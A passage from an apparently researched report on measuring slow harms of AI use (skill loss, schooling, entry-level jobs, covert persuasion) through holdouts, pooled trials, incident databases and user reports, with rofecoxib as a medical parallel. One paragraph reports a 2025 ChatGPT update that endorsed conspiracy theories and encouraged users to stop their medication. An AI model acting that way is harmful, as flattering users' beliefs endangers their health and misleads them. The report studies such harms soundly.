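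Later evidence from Norway is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (polyps are growths that may or may not be adenomas).

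| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. For experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for this change runs from 24% lower odds of detection to 12% higher. This excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31%, but not a loss half that size. The Polish interval runs from 11% to 47% lower odds, so a moderate loss would fit both studies, although they counted different growths.

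The Norwegian trial had weaknesses too. It again had no comparison group, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The doctors also knew they were taking part, which may have kept them alert, whereas the Polish researchers studied existing records.

Even a real loss of skill has to be weighed against what the tool adds. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which gathers scientists' comments for journalists, pointed out that AI still seems to find more cancers overall. A hospital that always has the software might reasonably accept a small decline in unaided detection, but it should worry more if it relies on doctors to notice what the software misses.

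Programmers who use AI may fail to learn a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, in which 52 mostly junior software engineers worked on a task using a programming library that was new to them. Engineers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Those with the assistant finished the task about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score much better than those who had it write everything, but they chose their own approach, so the reason may be that keener learners asked more questions.

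The trial is good evidence that an assistant can reduce how much people learn from a single task, but it can't show that using one for a year makes someone a worse programmer. An engineer who needed the same library every week might learn it eventually, and one who never needed it again would have lost very little.

### Schooling

Weak schooling would be among the hardest of these harms to reverse, because children go through each school year once and later lessons build on earlier ones. It is also a plausible harm, because pupils learn partly by struggling with problems and a chatbot lets them skip the struggle. Schools can measure any lost learning with exams that pupils take without AI.

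In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey. Over four 90-minute sessions, some pupils practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutoring version and some with only their books and notes. The tutoring version used guidance from teachers and gave hints without revealing the answer. All pupils then took an exam without AI.

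| Group | Practice score compared with books and notes | Exam score compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | About the same |

The safeguards prevented the harm, but the large improvement in practice scores did not carry over to the exam. A school that judged either product by those scores would have been misled about how much pupils had learned. Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so a school that waited for complaints would probably not have received any. The trial's main weakness is that each exam came straight after the practice session, so it measured what pupils took away from a lesson but not what they would know a year later.

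*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports a trial of 120 Brazilian undergraduates. Those who had studied a topic with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for those who had studied without it. This suggests that studying with ChatGPT can leave students knowing less weeks later, but the trial was small and covered only one topic.

Other trials have found large benefits. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that 194 Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a well-taught class, and in less time. In Nigeria, a World Bank team led by De Simone (2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in which teachers guided pupils' use of a chatbot. Pupils in the programme scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils who had no extra lessons,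 so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching time.

These results differ mainly because the products and lessons differed. Banning all chatbots from schools would prevent the harm that Bastani and colleagues found, but pupils would also lose the gains seen at Harvard and in Nigeria. No trial has lasted long enough to detect the kind of harm in the reading-tutor example, where children struggled only after six years.

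### Entry-level hiring

Employers often give beginners routine work, such as simple code or first drafts, that AI can now do. If firms respond by hiring fewer beginners, people who never use AI could still be harmed, and in ten years firms could run short of experienced staff. A poor start to a career can also reduce earnings for years. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian men who graduated in a recession earned less than those who did not for about ten years.

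In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6% to 9%. After allowing for changes that affected each firm as a whole, they estimated a 13% decline in employment for young workers in the most exposed occupations relative to those in the least exposed.

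The economists knew which occupations AI could affect, but not which firms were using it. Young programmers might also have struggled even without AI, because American interest rates began to rise in 2022 and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The economists found much the same pattern when they left out technology firms, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

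Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, came closer to observing AI use. They examined 285,000 American firms and identified those adopting AI by their job advertisements for staff to introduce it. Junior employment fell at these firms relative to others, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. Firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways, including how much they want to cut costs.

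Other economists have found almost no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records. They ruled out average effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) at Yale's Budget Lab, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found no discernible disruption to American employment as a whole 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

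These findings conflict less than they seem, because young people are a small part of the workforce. If a tenth of the workers in an occupation are under 26, and their employment falls by 13%, total employment falls by only 1.3%. A study of averages could easily miss that. There is fairly strong American evidence that young workers in exposed occupations have done worse than others, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason. A government that blamed AI too quickly might neglect ordinary remedies for a weak job market.

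### Covert persuasion: a slow exposure that did little

Many people fear that chatbots could slowly change users' political opinions without their noticing. This warning passes most of the selection test, because AI is persuasive, more than a billion people use it and researchers can measure opinions cheaply. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested it with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

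The most likely explanation is that people who use a chatbot for recipes and emails don't hear much from it about economic policy, so eight weeks of covert persuasion may have contained less argument than one open conversation. The experiment covered a single policy, and a company that steered its users on many subjects for years might have a larger effect. A one-point shift could also decide a very close election. Still, open political persuasion probably deserves attention first.

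Repeated exposure seems to affect some beliefs. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a warm chatbot, compared with a cold one, strengthened people's belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the researchers found no significant difference a month later. The four-week group talked every weekday with a chatbot that seemed to have feelings, which may explain why the effect built up. Researchers therefore can't assume that prolonged exposure to an AI system is either harmless or powerful, and have to test each system for as long as people are likely to use it.

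### What would confirm or refute each warning

| Warning | Strongest evidence | Longest follow-up | What would confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Kirk and colleagues: warm chatbots increased attachment but did not change emotional health | About 12 months, without random assignment | Randomly chosen heavy users get help to cut down for a year. Confirmed if they become less lonely than those who carry on; refuted if a large trial finds no difference |
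| Skill loss | Budzyń and colleagues found a drop in unaided detection; Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change | About two years for inexperienced doctors | Some hospitals adopt AI later than others, in random order. Confirmed if unaided detection falls only where doctors have AI; refuted if it changes equally everywhere |
| Weaker schooling | Bastani and colleagues: an ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores, but one with safeguards did not | 45 days | Similar schools use different kinds of chatbot, or none, for several years. Confirmed if pupils with unrestricted chatbots do worse on exams without AI; refuted if they keep up |
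| Fewer entry-level jobs | Brynjolfsson and colleagues: a 13% relative decline for young workers in exposed occupations | About 33 months | Confirmed if junior hiring stays low at firms that adopt AI while recovering at similar firms that don't; refuted if it recovers at both as AI use grows |
| Covert political persuasion | Velez and colleagues: a shift of about 1 point | Eight weeks | Confirmed if a longer trial on several subjects finds opinions moving further each month; refuted if the shift stays near 1 point |

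## Keeping comparison groups and measuring slow change

Most tests that could settle whether these warnings are correct need people who go without an AI tool for a year or more, or who at least start using it later than others. Such people get harder to find every month. Researchers therefore have to decide early how small an effect they want to detect, since that determines how many people they need, and then choose a design that will still work once nearly everyone uses AI.

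### How many people a study needs

Researchers need about 16/d² people in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. (The 16 is roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the cut-off for significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance.) Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

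| Difference, in standard deviations | People in each of two equal groups | Total if only 5% are unexposed | Extra people per million below the old "minus 2" line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 4,200 | 13,200 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 16,800 | 6,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 67,400 | 2,800 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 421,000 | 1,100 |

The last column shows why such small effects matter. As with lead and IQ, a small shift in the average has a large effect at the extremes. If everyone's score falls by 0.2 standard deviations, the share below the line rises from about 2.3% to 3.6%. If a billion people used the product, even a fall of 0.02 standard deviations would put another 1.1 million of them below it.

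These figures apply if everyone's score falls by the same amount. If the same average fall of 0.05 came from one user in twenty losing a full standard deviation, about 6,800 extra people per million would end up below the line instead of 2,800. Researchers should therefore compare the lowest scores in each group as well as the averages.

The third column shows the effect of saturation. For a given total sample, precision depends on p(1 − p), where p is the unexposed share. This is 0.25 when half the sample is unexposed and 0.0475 when 5% is, so the total sample must be about 5.3 times as large to give the same precision. But the number of unexposed people needed falls from 6,400 to about 3,400 for an effect of 0.05, because the larger exposed group makes up some of the precision. A government could probably find 3,400 people. The harder problem is that the last 5% of junior programmers to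 avoid AI are likely to have unusual employers or strong opinions about it.

A trial can miss rare, severe harms. If none of n users has a particular crisis, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate researchers would see no cases 5% of the time. A trial in which none of 1,000 users became delusional is therefore compatible with a rate of three per thousand, which would be 3.6 million people among 1.2 billion users.

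### Long-term random holdouts

A random holdout is the strongest design because any later difference between the groups that is too large to be explained by chance is an effect of being offered the product. Researchers can also return years later to measure outcomes nobody considered at the start.

Technology companies already run many such experiments, mostly to find out whether advertisements work. *Close Enough?* (2022) analyses 663 of them on Facebook. The median experiment covered 7.4 million people, withheld the advertisement from 10% of them and lasted 30 days. A few experiments last much longer. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Facebook began in 2013. The company randomly places 0.5% of users, including new ones as they join, in a group that sees no advertisements in its main feed for as long as they use Facebook.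 *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment that Twitter began with its recommendation algorithm in June 2016. Twitter put 1% of accounts in a control group and 4% in a treatment group for the life of the account.

In 2022 Brynjolfsson's team used Facebook's holdout, a randomly assigned group of users who see no advertisements, to test whether advertisements make the site less valuable to its users. They offered 53,083 people various sums to leave for a month. The median amount people required was $31.95 without advertisements and $31.04 with them, and the survey was probably large enough to detect a gap of $3.18. The comparison still had problems despite random assignment, because only about 4% of the people who saw the invitation answered the main question, and the response rate was higher in the group without advertisements.

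The comparison also can't show what would happen if nobody saw advertisements, since prices and products would change too. Similarly, withholding a chatbot from individual pupils would not reveal harms that all pupils share, such as teachers no longer trusting essays. To detect those harms, a company would have to withhold the chatbot from whole schools.

People in a holdout may also use a rival product. If half of them do, and the rival has the same effect, the difference between the groups shrinks by half and researchers need four times as many people to detect it. Guingrich and Graziano mention an earlier chatbot trial whose comparison group could use AI as they normally would, so it measured the effect of extra use rather than the effect of using AI at all. Researchers have to compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to, because those who break the rules differ from those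 who keep them, and moving them to the other group would bias the comparison. They also have to accept that the result will understate the effect of actual use, and record what everyone actually did.

If a company waits for a warning and then withdraws its product from a few randomly chosen users, it could miss any effect that outlasts use. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved political attitudes in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Among those already using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect, even though that group was three times as large, so a researcher who had tested only withdrawal would have concluded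 that the algorithm did nothing. One reason for the difference seems to be that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also be easier to influence in this way, so the two results are not perfectly comparable.

A holdout is still useful when models change often. The comparison measures the effect of three years' access to whatever chatbots were available at the time. It can't show which model was responsible, but if the company adds new people every year, as Facebook does, researchers can compare those who started with different models.

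The main drawback of keeping a comparison group is that some people go without something useful and the company loses their business. In its experiment, Facebook gave up nearly all the advertising it could have shown to one user in 200, which suggests that companies can bear such a loss when they want to know the result.

### Staggered rollout

A company that refuses to withhold a product for years may still agree to release it in stages, with the order chosen at random. Everyone gets it eventually, which makes the delay easier to defend. Facebook's rollout to American colleges was staggered but not random.

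A staggered rollout works best for harms that appear before the later group gets the system. Suppose an AI tutor lowers reading scores by 0.02 standard deviations for each year of use, and half the schools get it two years before the rest. By the end of those two years the gap is 0.04 standard deviations, and researchers would need 10,000 pupils in each group to detect it reliably. Once both groups use the tutor, the early schools will stay 0.04 behind if the loss keeps growing at the same rate. If the loss levels off after a few years, the later schools will eventually lose as much as the early ones and the gap will close, which someone could easily mistake for recovery.

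Researchers also have to assign whole schools to each group, and pupils at one school tend to resemble each other, so each extra pupil provides less information. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools, and researchers test 50 pupils per school, they need 5.9 times as many pupils as they would if they assigned pupils one by one. To detect an effect of 0.05, each group would need about 38,000 pupils in some 750 schools. An education ministry could do this as part of a national rollout, but a university could hardly do it alone.

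### Panels enrolled before use

If nobody will randomise access, researchers can recruit people before they start using AI and follow them as some take it up. The early measurements show whether future users were already lonelier or weaker at maths. They also save money, because adjusting for people's first scores cuts the required sample by about half if first and later scores have a correlation of 0.7. A panel can't remove the influence of other events in people's lives.

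It is probably too late to recruit a typical group of university students in a rich country who have not used AI. But most children who turn four and most apprentices who start training each year have not yet relied on AI for the skills they are about to learn. Testing a sample of each new group would provide a baseline every year, although later groups would have grown up among parents and teachers who use AI.

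If 10% of a panel's members leave every year, only 53% remain after six years, so researchers who want 6,400 people at the end have to recruit about 12,000. The problem is worse if people who are harmed are more likely to leave. Suppose AI lowers the scores of a tenth of users by one standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, for an average loss of 0.1 standard deviations. If half of the harmed users drop out, but only a fifth of the others, the measured loss falls to 0.065. Paying people to stay and contacting those who leave would help, though both are expensive over six years.

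### Comparisons between places

Researchers can also compare towns, school districts or countries where AI use differs. This is cheap when exam results or health records already exist, and it can capture effects on people who never use AI, such as a change in how teachers teach.

Comparing places dilutes the effect, however. If a chatbot lowers scores by 0.1 standard deviations among its users, and 70% of pupils use it in one town but 30% in another, the towns' averages will differ by only 0.04. Testing 10,000 pupils in each town would make that difference measurable, but two towns can easily differ by 0.04 for reasons unrelated to AI. Testing more pupils won't solve this problem; researchers need more towns, and preferably several years of results from before chatbots arrived. They also need places to adopt AI for reasons unrelated to pupils' prospects. If a district buys an AI tutor because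 its results are already falling, the tutor will look harmful.

### Periodic testing without the tool

The last design needs no unexposed group because it tests AI users during short periods without AI. A hospital might ask doctors to work without AI for a few days every six months, or a school might set one exam on paper, while researchers track how well people do. This design can measure skill loss but not loneliness, because an afternoon without an AI companion doesn't undo the effects of a month with one.

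Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, recommend tracking adults' unaided performance, especially early in their careers. They suspect that relying on AI does the most damage to skills people are still learning, but say this needs measuring first. Few developers plan this kind of monitoring. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a plan for surveillance after release.

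Small tests of unaided performance are unreliable. Suppose doctors using no AI find adenomas in 28% of colonoscopies. To detect a fall to 26%, a hospital network would need about 7,700 unaided examinations before the change and 7,700 after it, roughly ten times as many as in the Polish study. Even a clear fall might mean only that people do badly on the first morning without a familiar tool, so tests should last long enough for them to readjust. A steady decline could also have other causes, as could the one in the Polish study, so it would help if some departments adopted AI later, for comparison.

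Testing can also harm patients, who get worse care on test days if the software does help find growths. Hospitals could avoid this by testing doctors on recorded examinations, but recordings wouldn't test how well doctors steer the camera to a growth.

### Rofecoxib: a common disease and scattered trials

Rofecoxib, a drug Merck sold as Vioxx, did harm that doctors could not see in individual patients but that researchers could have found by combining trials. Merck launched it in 1999 as an arthritis painkiller that was gentler on the stomach than older ones. About 80 million people had taken it by 30 September 2004, when Merck withdrew it because it caused heart attacks and strokes.

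Heart attacks are common among people old enough to have arthritis. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, put the yearly risk for a man aged 65 to 74 at one in 50, according to HealthDay's *FDA Whistleblower Warns of Cox-2 Risks* (2005). In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, he told senators that his own study had found that low-dose rofecoxib raised the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death by about half compared with a rival drug. With that increase, a doctor with 100 such patients would see about three heart attacks a year instead of two, and couldn't tell which one the drug had caused.

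Reports from doctors therefore revealed very little. On the day of the withdrawal, Steven Galson of the FDA said that separating heart disease caused by a drug from the millions of other cases was "almost impossible". Pink Sheet's *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx* (2004) also quotes Peter Kim, Merck's head of research, who said that worldwide reports had raised no concern. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, examined the World Health Organization's collection of reports and found that the number of reported heart attacks did not pass the usual signal threshold until the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already leaving the market. Of the 2,422 cases eventually collected, 93% had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after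 the danger was public. The researchers counted just three diagnostic terms, so they may have missed some earlier reports.

Medical records might have given an earlier warning. Patadia and colleagues found that records covering 30 million Europeans showed a signal in the third quarter of 2000. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* (2026) reports that British records could have produced one within two years of launch. Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, found that heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals had become unusually high by January 2000, eight months after the drug's introduction. But all these researchers already knew which drug and disease to look for. The records were also a poor guide to the size of the risk, since the British study estimated an 18% increase with one method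 and 83% with another.

The best early evidence came from randomised trials. In 2000 a Merck trial called VIGOR found about five times as many heart attacks among patients taking high doses of rofecoxib as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen was protecting the heart. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. Later studies of patients' records estimated that it prevented about 14%. The FDA added information about the risk to rofecoxib's label in April 2002, but Graham told senators that this did not reduce prescriptions of the high dose.

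Other trials had placebo groups, but each was too small to be convincing alone. Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled 30 of them, with 20,152 participants, in the order their data became available. HCPLive reports that 21 of the trials had finished by December 2000. The table shows what someone keeping a running total would have found at each date.

| Data available by | Risk of a heart attack, stroke, similar event or death, relative to placebo | 95% confidence interval |
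|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93–5.81 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00–1.96 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07–1.80 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16–1.76 |

The first estimate was too uncertain to rely on, but from mid-2001 the figure hardly moved. A running total would have provided borderline evidence of harm more than three years before the withdrawal, and fairly strong evidence by April 2002. Counting only heart attacks and including trials against other painkillers gives evidence of harm even earlier. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk was 2.3 times as high with rofecoxib as in the comparison groups. However, checking a running total repeatedly requires a stricter threshold than a single test, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

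Merck rejected the analysis by Ross's team as flawed. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that every member of the team had consulted for people suing the company, and that six of the trials became known only through those lawsuits. Those six included 36% of the patients studied before Merck's final trial. The company's defenders could also cite *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, which says that conclusive evidence from large enough randomised trials "was lacking". No single trial provided such evidence, which is the main reason to pool them.

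The trial that ended sales of rofecoxib was meant to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) report that 2,586 patients took rofecoxib or a placebo for up to three years. Forty-six people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, making the rate about twice as high on rofecoxib. The difference seemed to emerge only after 18 months, though pooled trials shorter than six months also pointed to about twice as many heart attacks. More people stopped taking rofecoxib than placebo (32% against 25%), often because of high blood pressure. Since the researchers counted events only until 14 days after the last dose, they could have missed some harm among the patients most likely to suffer it.

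Graham applied the risks from Merck's trials to American patients and estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden deaths. The estimate is rough because it assumes that ordinary patients faced the same relative risk as people in the trials. But even the lower figure is far above the 2,422 cases that people eventually reported to the World Health Organization.

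Like heart attacks, loneliness and poor exam results are common, so complaints about chatbots are unlikely to reveal a modest increase in either. Pooling the results of many trials could reveal one. A trial with 640 people in each group can reliably detect effects only down to about 0.16 standard deviations, whereas ten such trials together can detect effects of 0.05. Pooling would require companies and universities to use the same few questionnaires and tests, register every trial before it starts, and release even uninteresting results. Combining a hundred four-week trials would give a very precise estimate of the effects at four weeks, but it would not show what happens later.

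### The ethics of withholding a useful tool

A holdout deprives some people of a tool that may help them, and the loss can be large. If an AI tutor raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, as the after-school programme in Nigeria did, pupils who wait three years for it give up a substantial known benefit to help detect a harm that may not exist. Most people would find that hard to justify. The case for a holdout is stronger when experts disagree about which group will do better over time. In the Chicago trial of DES, the women who took a placebo fared better in the long run, as did their daughters.

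Holdouts can also be small. To detect an effect of d standard deviations, a company with a vast number of users needs only about 8/d² people without the product, half the usual figure, because its exposed group is effectively unlimited. For an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, that is 20,000 people. If half of them use a rival product, the company needs 80,000, and if 30% of those drop out, it would need to start with about 114,000. For OpenAI, that would be fewer than one user in 10,000.

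Consent is harder to arrange. The researchers who used Facebook's holdout note that no ethics board reviewed their study. Few people would mind missing advertisements, but secretly denying a student a study aid is more serious. Gauthier and colleagues had ethical approval and paid volunteers who knew which feed they were supposed to use. Paying volunteers also reduces low response. If only 4% of people answered an on-screen survey, as on Facebook, a company would need about two million people in its holdout to get 80,000 answers. But volunteers know what they are missing, which may affect their answers.

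Researchers can often form a comparison group without withholding a product completely. They can delay it for some people, or compare two versions, such as a companion app with and without messages that discourage users from leaving. Comparing versions is the easiest option to defend, but it can detect only harms that differ between them. If both versions replace time with friends to the same extent, the trial will not detect that harm.

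### What AI companies have published

None of the best-known studies by AI companies uses a long-term holdout to measure effects on well-being or skill. OpenAI's four-week trial with MIT had no unexposed group, and Anthropic's experiment with engineers covered a single task. The paper accompanying OpenAI's trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), also tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode through three months of usage records, again without an unexposed group.

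Companies may have longer experiments that they have not published. Facebook's holdout had been running for about nine years when Brynjolfsson's team surveyed its members. Avinash Collis, who was on the team, says in slides on *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that they "stumbled upon" it. AI companies that test new features on random groups could already have suitable comparison groups, even if they have never asked those users about loneliness.

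Weak studies are also easy to ignore. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that the four-week study gave safety researchers the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to three employees, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The criticism of the study was fair, but a holdout could have answered it. It may be too late to run one for chatbots as a whole in some countries, but each new feature, such as a more affectionate voice or a longer memory, starts with no users. A company could withhold the feature from 20,000 consenting people for two years and, every six months, ask them and a similar number who have it the same questions about friendship.

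## Collecting reports and usage data, and what the law requires

Researchers can use a holdout to answer only the questions they think to ask. The doctors who ran the Chicago trial of DES had no reason to ask about cancer in the patients' daughters twenty years later. The first sign of an unexpected harm is more likely to come from information people already produce for other reasons, such as complaints, clinic notes, public posts and company records. These sources often reveal sudden harms but are much worse at revealing slow ones, because someone has to connect a change in a person's life with a product the person started using years earlier.

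### Reports from users and clinicians

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that ChatGPT was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. The company withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that complaints like these are valuable enough to collect systematically. It proposes that people affected by a particular AI system should be able to report bad experiences to an administrator, who would look for patterns and act on them. The administrator could be the company itself, a regulator, or a customer such as a hospital. A hospital that pooled its doctors' reports about an AI note-taking tool might discover, for example, that the tool makes mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule.

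The GPT-4o complaints worked because the change was sudden and produced screenshots that people wanted to share. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that social media favours such problems. A formal reporting system would help with less striking problems, but it would still depend on users noticing them. The pupils in the Turkish trial hadn't noticed that they were learning less, so they wouldn't have reported it.

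Clinicians who ask the right questions may notice changes that patients miss. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) want doctors to ask about chatbots whenever they assess new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour, just as they ask about drugs. The questions would cover which chatbots the patient uses, for how long, whether at night, and what happens when the patient stops. Doctors would record the answers in a standard form so that researchers could combine them. The team also suggests adapting the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects of medicines, to cover mental harm from AI.

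Asking patients about their chatbot use would take little effort, and similar questions might have revealed DES's effect on fertility sooner. But if doctors ask only patients who are already ill, they will meet many heavy chatbot users and learn nothing about the heavy users who are well. Au Yeung and colleagues also point out that journals and newspapers are more likely to report dramatic cases, and that a chatbot may supply the content of a delusion without having caused it.

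### How medicine turns reports into signals

Drug regulators can't investigate every report, so they use a disproportionality ratio to find products that attract an unusually large share of one kind of complaint.

| | Reports of loneliness | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One companion app | 120 | 1,880 | 2,000 |
| All other AI products | 360 | 17,640 | 18,000 |

Loneliness accounts for 6% of the reports about the app and 2% of the reports about everything else. The simplest disproportionality ratio, the proportional reporting ratio, divides one share by the other:

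(120 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (360 ÷ 18,000) = 0.06 ÷ 0.02 = 3

A ratio of 1 would mean that loneliness was no more common among complaints about the app than among complaints about other products. A ratio of 3, based on 120 reports, would usually be enough for a regulator to investigate further.

The ratio would not show how many users the app had made lonely. The 120 reports could come from an app with 100,000 users or one with 100 million, and nobody knows what fraction of lonely users complain. The ratio can also change while loneliness stays the same. If a billing fault brings in 2,000 extra complaints about the app, the ratio falls to 1.5. If a news story prompts another 240 lonely users to write in, it rises to about 8. If every AI product made its users equally lonely, the ratio would stay near 1, because the regulator would be comparing the app with equally harmful products.

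The method works best for unusual conditions that appear soon after exposure. Dai and colleagues give the example of myocarditis, or heart inflammation, after Covid-19 vaccination. It typically appeared within days, and health authorities knew roughly how many doses they had given. The method is much less useful for common problems, such as the heart attacks that rofecoxib caused or loneliness among chatbot users.

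### Incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures from the news. The AI Incident Database, which also accepts submissions from the public, contained 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Slow harms rarely get into these collections because they don't produce an event for a journalist to cover. Experts also disagree about whether slow harms belong there. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a December 2025 meeting, records that some participants saw widespread job losses from automation as a reportable harm, while others saw them as a sign that the technology was working normally.

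Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check an incident database against better data. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, and no significant correlation appeared even after allowing for delays of up to six months.

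The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", using each source separately. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was therefore

(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This figure makes the database look slightly worse than it is. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, whereas the researchers assigned none of the state's months to the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The two sources could therefore have agreed in at most 46% of months, which would give a kappa of about 0.4. The database also included some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas with a human supervising. Still, the weak correlation doesn't depend on the phases, and it suggests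 that news stories are a poor guide to how often ordinary collisions happen.

California's mileage figures matter as much as its collision reports. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while the number per million miles fell, though possibly by chance. Without the mileage, nobody could tell whether the cars were becoming safer. The equivalent for chatbots would be hours of use, broken down by age and purpose, which outsiders seldom see. To study deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on a code-sharing site. Their statistical models could not interpret incident counts alone, so they recommend that panels of experts do so, much as public health officials interpret patchy data on disease.

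### Public posts

People discuss many experiences online that they would never report to a regulator. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues used an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model identified 575,000 as being about harm from AI and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, including dependence on AI and grief at losing an AI companion. Posts about grief jumped in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and the method could have revealed each jump within days.

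The researchers checked the filter by hand on 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. About 70% of the accepted posts were about AI harm (its precision), and it had caught 97% of the relevant posts in the sample (its recall). This recall figure is too high for the whole collection, where rejected posts outnumber accepted ones by about nine to one. The filter appears to have wrongly rejected one of the 50 posts. If it did so at the same rate throughout, it missed about 100,000 relevant posts, and its recall was nearer 80%. One error in 50 is too few to estimate that rate reliably, but either level of recall would be enough to spot a sudden surge.

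A slow harm would appear as a gradual rise in one kind of Reddit post, which could equally mean that more people were using chatbots or had read about the problem. Over 70% of the collected posts described harm to the writer, and they contained little about effects on society as a whole. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male and American. Rowe and colleagues leave open whether users' worries reliably predict later harm.

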